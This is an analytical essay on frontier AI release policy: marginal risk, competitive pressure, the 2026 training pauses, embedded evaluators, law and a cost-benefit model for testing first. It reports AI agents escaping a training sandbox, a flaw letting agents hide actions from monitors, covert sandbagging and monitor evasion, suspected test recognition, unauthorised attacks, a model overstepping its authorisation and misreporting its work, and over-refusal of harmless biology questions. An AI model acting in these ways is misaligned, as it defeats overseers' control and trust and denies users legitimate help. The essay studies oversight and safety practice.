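Competing firms that have cut safety tests can agree to restore them on the same date and let outsiders verify that they have. Each firm can cut its tests again if another cheats. The agreement works only if every serious competitor joins, because a firm that stays out, perhaps in another country, can take the customers who want the newest model soonest.

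### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Company C judged its agent only by its marginal risk, the danger it added to what was already available. A good argument for this measure is that if people can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a new model prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone. Anthropic used this argument about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and OpenAI used it about gpt-oss.

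The trouble is that each release becomes part of the market against which reviewers judge the next one. Suppose ten releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent. Every reviewer sees a small increase, but the total is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or a rise of 63 per cent. A limit of 10 per cent per release would have allowed all ten. A limit of 10 per cent above the starting level would have blocked the second, which takes the total to 10.25 per cent.

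Two models can also each serve as a reason to keep the other available. If both offer the same dangerous ability, withdrawing only one changes almost nothing, so each has a marginal risk near zero, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

Measuring from a fixed date avoids much of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a fixed date for abilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models, which rises with each dangerous release. A model could therefore count as dangerous by the 2021 standard and still be released with weaker safeguards because competing models are also dangerous.

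Usually nobody is responsible for the total risk from all available models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so written norms were spreading, but most risk management was still voluntary. A reviewer can at least ask how much that total has risen since a fixed date, as well as how much the new model adds.

### What companies did when rivals moved

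Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly because of concerns about false and offensive answers. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation about recalibrating how much risk Google would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked colleagues not to launch it.

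These events fit the early steps of the ratchet, but Google may instead have simply concluded from ChatGPT's popularity that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes. Investors were less tolerant, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after a Bard advertisement included a false claim about a space telescope. Google still opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

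OpenAI put its response to rivals in writing in April 2025. Under a clause in the *Preparedness Framework*, it can lower its safeguards in a field if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable ones. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
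- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The third condition limits the damage, because two companies with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. But a third company with almost no safeguards would lower the minimum for both. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, might qualify if OpenAI judged its abilities to be High.

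The clause doesn't require OpenAI to raise its safeguards again. If the rival's model has open weights, nobody can withdraw it, so the reason for the lower safeguards could last for years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any lowering of safeguards under the clause so far.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

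In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow down together. His call is consistent with dropping the pledge, since a firm in the game can refuse to be the only one testing and still want everyone to test. But a firm that only wanted to slow its rivals might make the same call, so the concessions Anthropic is willing to make are better evidence of its motives.

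The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a rough test of what rivals do when a leading model becomes unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch at the US government's request. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The episode is therefore better evidence for government pressure than for voluntary restraint. The pressure had limited reach, since Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the same month.

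To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. The government can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments, so the company has a reason to honor them whatever its rivals do.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held its largest planned training run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

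An earlier written promise seems to have helped. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached that level. But the framework also said that OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model became Critical. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was still rewriting them.

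Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. In her view, pacing means taking as many weeks as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic may not take enough time. It also reports that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Precautions can be harder to restore after the people who understood them have left.

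OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environment. The agents escaped from isolated machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

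The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

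The two pauses lasted 25 days in total and led to repairs that OpenAI might otherwise have postponed. They are good evidence that a leading developer will accept a short, expensive delay after an alarming incident, but weaker evidence that it would give up its lead, because 25 days is much shorter than the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones earlier in the year. OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be a harder test.

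### Outside evaluators

Amodei's first proposed step was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. An agreement to slow down needs something like this, because a company can't easily tell how carefully a rival tests its models. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the withheld information.

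Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have relaxed its position. Its other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of their agreements. The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

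| Evaluator | What it examines | Time or staff | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
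| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified | Covers one training run, with the scope of a second assessment still open |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a further eight planned for 2027 | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not specified | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

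OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects because employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

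Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal. This makes it harder for OpenAI to hide that a dispute exists, though the underlying fact may stay secret.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak knew the work well as OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, but he was also in dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have a standard for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

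In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This is a serious omission because competitors would need that information to decide whether to restore their own tests.

By December 2026, Anthropic had begun to carry out its commitment and OpenAI had arranged limited trials. If Apollo's four-month period began in mid-November, it will end in March 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Nobody can judge whether companies will act on the findings until an evaluator reports a problem that would be expensive to fix.

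### What the law requires

The companies can still withdraw from most of these arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to have their safety controls independently assessed. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may be embarrassed but won't be fined.

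California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit this law and the EU's Code of Practice. But the California law doesn't require an independent audit. Developers only have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

The EU's Code goes further and commits signatories to having qualified outsiders test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. But companies can choose not to sign the Code.

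California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is probably far less than a leading developer could earn by releasing a model a month early. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the game, a firm has a reason to restore tests on its own only if the fine is larger than what it gains by cutting them.

Lawmakers also have to decide what to require. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A law requiring eight weeks of today's tests might do that, since models are getting better at recognising tests. Requiring companies to give outside evaluators access would probably stay useful for longer, because the evaluators could change their methods as models change.

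Lawsuits may make carelessness more expensive for developers before new laws do. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the state proves its case and wins a large penalty, other developers will have a reason to test more carefully even if their competitors don't.

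## Deciding before release when patching later is not enough

A lawsuit can punish a developer only after a release has done harm. Before the release, the developer has to decide whether the model needs more testing, knowing that a delay would cost money and postpone any benefits. The case for waiting is strongest when nobody could undo the harm, for reasons economists explained half a century ago.

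### Why waiting has a value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Building can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still build after learning more about the land's value. They showed that an owner who weighs only the expected benefits of building against the expected costs will build too readily, because that comparison ignores what the owner could learn by waiting. This holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

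Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something in the meantime that could change the decision. A developer that sets a finished model aside for two months without testing it loses two months of benefits and gains nothing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model yields 10 units of benefit a month for a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a dangerous fault, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Two months of testing would reveal the fault, and the developer wouldn't release a model that had it. Let u be the share of the loss that later fixes can't avert. As in the formula for residual harm, u rises when fixes are slow, when the developer can't reach copies of the model and when little of the damage can be undone.

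The two choices are worth:

- release now: 12 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 × u = 120 − 50u
- test first: 0.95 × 10 × 10 = 95

Testing first is better if u, the share of the loss that later fixes cannot avert, is above 0.5. If u is below 0.5, the developer should release the model now and patch it later.

A developer that asked only whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harm would release in every case. Even if fixes avert no harm (u = 1), releasing now is worth 70, but testing first is worth 95. The two-month delay alone would lower the value from 70 to 50, but what the developer learns from the tests adds 45, a gain the hasty landowner overlooks.

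Real tests miss some faults. If they catch 60 per cent of dangerous models, the developer releases 97 models in 100, two of them dangerous, and testing first is worth 97 − 20u. This raises the limit for u from 0.5 to about 0.77.

In general, testing first is better if

u > b × m / (p × c × L) + b × (T − m) / L

where b is the monthly benefit, m the months of testing, T the months counted from today, p the chance that the model is dangerous, c the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and L the loss. The first term compares the benefits lost during testing with the expected loss that the tests could catch. The second covers the benefits of a dangerous model that the developer decides to withhold.

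| Change to the example | Test first if u is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| The loss is 2,000 | 0.25 |
| The tests catch 60% of dangerous models | 0.77 |
| The tests take four months | 0.88 |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 0.3 |
| The chance of danger is 1% | Never, because the limit exceeds 1 |
| The model adds only 2 a month to what users already have | 0.1 |

If the tests are perfect and no fix can avert the loss, testing before release is better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2.2 per cent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but a reviewer only has to judge whether it is above or below this figure, which often doesn't require a precise estimate.

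Poor tests make the model no safer, even though they raise the limit and so seem to favour release. If the loss is 3,000 and fixes avert none of it, releasing now is worth −30. If the tests also catch nothing, releasing after two months is worth −50, so the best choice is not to release at all, which is worth 0. If the tests caught 60 per cent of dangerous models, testing first would be worth 37.

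The developer can also let a small group use the model during the tests. If this yields a tenth of the usual benefit, the group gains 2 units over the two months. The trial is worth running if a dangerous model has less than a 4 per cent chance of causing the 1,000-unit loss while only that group has access.

### How growing capability changes the inputs

More capable models tend to raise u and L, and they may lower c. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for hacking.

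Attacks are getting faster relative to defence. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete by themselves had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, the tasks become nearly six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the older rate. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

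UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks without active defenders. In its account of the tests, UK AISI described models exploiting vulnerabilities on their own, which would take human professionals days.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra, with up to 64 helper agents, was told to find and exploit unknown flaws in a real operating system and web browser. Experts supervised it but gave no hints. Within 12 hours, Astra turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It typically takes weeks for maintainers to fix a flaw and users to install the fix, so an attacker with these abilities would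 have plenty of time to exploit it.

Monitoring by the developer only partly closes this gap. OpenAI's monitor reviews Astra's reasoning and actions as they happen and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can occur before the pause.

The largest possible loss is also growing. OpenAI prepares for three catastrophes involving Astra: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It is less clear how close Astra comes to causing them. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no success against fully hardened targets.

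That seems to conflict with OpenAI's results on the hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI gave Astra web access and many helpers, while Irregular kept it off the internet, and the two may also define "hardened" differently. A reviewer should give more weight to the higher result, because a capable attacker will keep looking for the setup that works best.

Agents also do more each day as they get cheaper to run. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models are priced the same per token. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if customers give Astra three times as many tasks, the total number of flags rises by about half.

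The most worrying evidence is of faults that tests and monitors miss. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor given only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test it caught none. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also checks the model's actions, did little better. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

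The system card also reports a related problem that UK AISI found. A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and without writing any, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that would take a person 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI instructed Astra to deceive in the sandbagging tests, so the results show what it can do but are weak evidence of what it tends to do. Monitors did well in other tests, and one with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every attack on a decoy target, even when Astra was told to hide the attack. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

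GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and continued the trend. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Its scores on OpenAI's basic biology tests fell slightly, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back when it recognised it was being tested. Nobody has shown this, and different methods could also explain the disagreement. Either way, a low score on one set of tests is poor evidence that the model is safe.

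GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI warns that such a model could alter test code or training data in ways that look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but weaken the safety measures of later models. People would have to discover this damage before they could repair it.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of danger in each field that the company tracks most closely.

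| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
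| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the release of a model rated High in biology or hacking. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. The framework requires only security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement, although OpenAI says it added monitoring and containment for GPT-6.2 Astra.

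OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on what the law requires, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far below the one for severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the governance framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds enough protection. OpenAI also records why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable events would undermine that judgment.

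Both frameworks depend on tests that can more easily show a model is dangerous than show it is safe. OpenAI therefore treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded from further tests that Astra met the threshold. This approach fits the worked example, in which a small chance of danger justifies more tests.

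### The safeguards on Astra

A dangerous request to Astra has to get past several safeguards. Training makes the model refuse many of them. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or biology. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and can block it. For riskier uses, another classifier checks the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer and pauses the reply while a second check runs. OpenAI can also apply stricter limits to an account that keeps making suspicious requests, or close it.

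OpenAI found new jailbreaks that people could use to get help developing attacks, and it added countermeasures. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. That is encouraging, but the firms searched for a limited time and attackers can keep looking.

The safeguards also make the model less useful to honest users. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests the non-profit thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra answered only 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent, so a biologist with a legitimate question was more than four times as likely to get no useful answer.

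The strongest control also doesn't cover some customers' use. The monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can't pause certain API requests because it can't link them into one conversation.

### Staged access for Astra, no release for GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave customers access to Astra in stages, starting on 3 September with organisations in its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity. Users on the free and cheapest plans got no access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

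OpenAI also limited advanced security work to its small group of testers at first, and planned to extend it to a wider group of approved defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for code that proves a flaw can be exploited, while the version for approved defenders completed 92 per cent.

Restricting the dangerous ability is probably more useful than giving some users a head start. A head start of a few days can expose an obvious fault, but OpenAI took more than three days to act on GPT-4o's flattery, and one of Anthropic's test incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Restricting the ability protects people for as long as the restriction lasts. OpenAI tightened this restriction further for GPT-6.2 Astra, limiting access to reduced hacking safeguards at launch to a smaller group that it approves separately.

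OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because the model might exceed its authorisation and because of how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Unprecedented hacking ability | Exceeding its authorisation and reporting its work poorly |
| Where the harm would start | Mostly with people who want to attack something | With any customer's ordinary task |
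| What the public gave up by waiting | The whole advance over GPT-5.6 | Only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra |
| Decision | Staged release | No release |

This difference makes sense even though Astra's abilities were already Critical. OpenAI could withhold advanced hacking from most users and leave the rest of the model useful, but it couldn't do the same with a tendency to overstep, which might appear whenever an agent books a flight or edits a file. Withholding an upgrade also gives up little benefit. In the worked example, a model that adds only 2 units a month is worth testing first if u is above 0.1.

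In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the public information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, who wants independent oversight of release decisions, warned that a model trained to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may still have the fault in other situations.

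His warning applies to the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its system card, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable scores for the shelved model, so outsiders can't tell how much the delay improved the model it released.

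### A procedure for reviewers

These decisions suggest a procedure that a reviewer could use for any model:

1. Rank the possible harms by the loss that later fixes couldn't avert, and test for the largest first. Help with weapons comes before a rude tone, even though users will complain about the tone sooner. The tests should use the model without its refusals and with good tools, on problems that it can't have seen. Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with another that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.
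2. Write down what counts as a pass before the tests start, and treat an unclear result as a fail. Someone outside the company should run some of the tests, since outsiders reached different conclusions about GPT-6.2 Astra.
3. Choose the widest form of access that the results support, using the table below.
4. Set stop conditions before launch. Each one needs a trigger that staff can observe, a person with the authority to act, a time limit and a list of what that person will switch off.
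5. Repeat the relevant tests after a material change. Tse and colleagues include changes to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools and the way the developer releases it.

| What the reviewer finds | Suitable access |
|---|---|
| Fixes can reach every copy and avert most of the harm | General release with monitoring |
| The harm could be severe, but the developer can confine the dangerous ability to people it has checked and can watch | Limited access |
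| The fault appears in ordinary use, or one event could cause an unacceptable loss and no safeguard has passed a realistic test | No release |

Limited access works only if the developer can enforce the limits. It fails if users can pass the ability on, for instance by sharing an account or saving a method that works without the model.

Stop conditions for an agent might include these:

- An agent breaks into a system that it had no permission to use. The person on duty cuts off all agents' access to tools within an hour.
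- Someone finds a jailbreak that works for many kinds of dangerous request. The developer switches off the affected ability until a fix has passed a test.
- The monitor stops working. Agents stop too until it is running again.
- An outside test contradicts the results on which the developer based the release. The model goes back to limited access while staff investigate.

A developer that negotiates these conditions during an incident will probably choose weaker ones, because by then customers depend on the model and every hour offline costs money.

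Open weights need a stricter limit because nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that starts with closed access can still release the weights later. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. A green model is acceptable even after malicious modification, so the developer can publish it. The developer stages or restricts access to a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one.

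### Deadlines for reporting incidents

When a safeguard fails after release, the developer may have to report the incident by a deadline. California and New York set deadlines by law, while the EU's Code applies only to its signatories.

| Rule | Incident | Time allowed after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's Act | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
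| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious incidents | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A report to the authorities doesn't stop the harm. Astra's attack on the operating system took 12 hours, so 30 attempts of that length could run back to back in the 15 days the law allows for the report. Stop conditions therefore have to work within minutes or hours.

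These rules also cover reports to officials and don't ensure that victims find out quickly. OpenAI says it will report within the legal deadlines and consider whether to contact anyone else. A company should set itself a shorter deadline for warning people who can still protect themselves, such as someone whose password was stolen.

### Delay can also do lasting harm

Delaying a release can cause irreversible losses. A patient who dies during a two-month delay can't benefit from a treatment the model later helps find, and a patch the model writes later can't undo a break-in at a hospital. The monthly benefit, b, should therefore include avoiding these losses. If b in the worked example is 20 instead of 10, the limit for u rises to 1, and releasing now is always at least as good as waiting.

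A delay only postpones other benefits. If users get a full year of benefits after the two months of testing, the limit falls to 0.12. A reviewer should therefore ask which benefits a delay would destroy and which it would postpone. OpenAI's account of Astra's delay gives no estimate of either, although OpenAI accepts that the safeguards will slow or stop some legitimate security work.

Giving defenders access first reduces what they lose when public release is delayed. An approved defender can use nearly all of Astra's ability to check flaws, so the delay takes little away from that defender. A volunteer maintainer without approval loses much more. OpenAI could reduce that loss by approving maintainers faster, without giving the same ability to everyone.

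A delay also prevents less harm if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, which adds to the pressure to release. L should then include only the loss that the developer's own release would add. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. Two months of testing fit within that gap, but withholding a model for years would achieve much less unless others did the same.

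### Tests miss what use reveals

Supporters of early release are right that no laboratory test finds everything. In one of OpenAI's pre-release tests, which used very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Astra's clean result was a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of test. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

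But UK AISI's finding also came from a test, so no customer had to be attacked first. Tests can reveal behaviour that nobody has noticed in ordinary use. UK AISI called its agents' conduct in the July incident "possible, sustained, and new", although that test also reached real people.

Learning from use comes too late if the first sign of a fault is a catastrophe. Use by a small, monitored group can provide much of the same information at lower risk. At first, OpenAI restricted Astra's use even among its own staff, and that experience shaped the monitoring customers now get.

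A small trial will still miss rare faults. If 1,000 people each give an agent 100 tasks, and a fault appears in one task in a million, the trial has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The developer will probably first see the fault after general release, and the harm it does will depend on the stop conditions.
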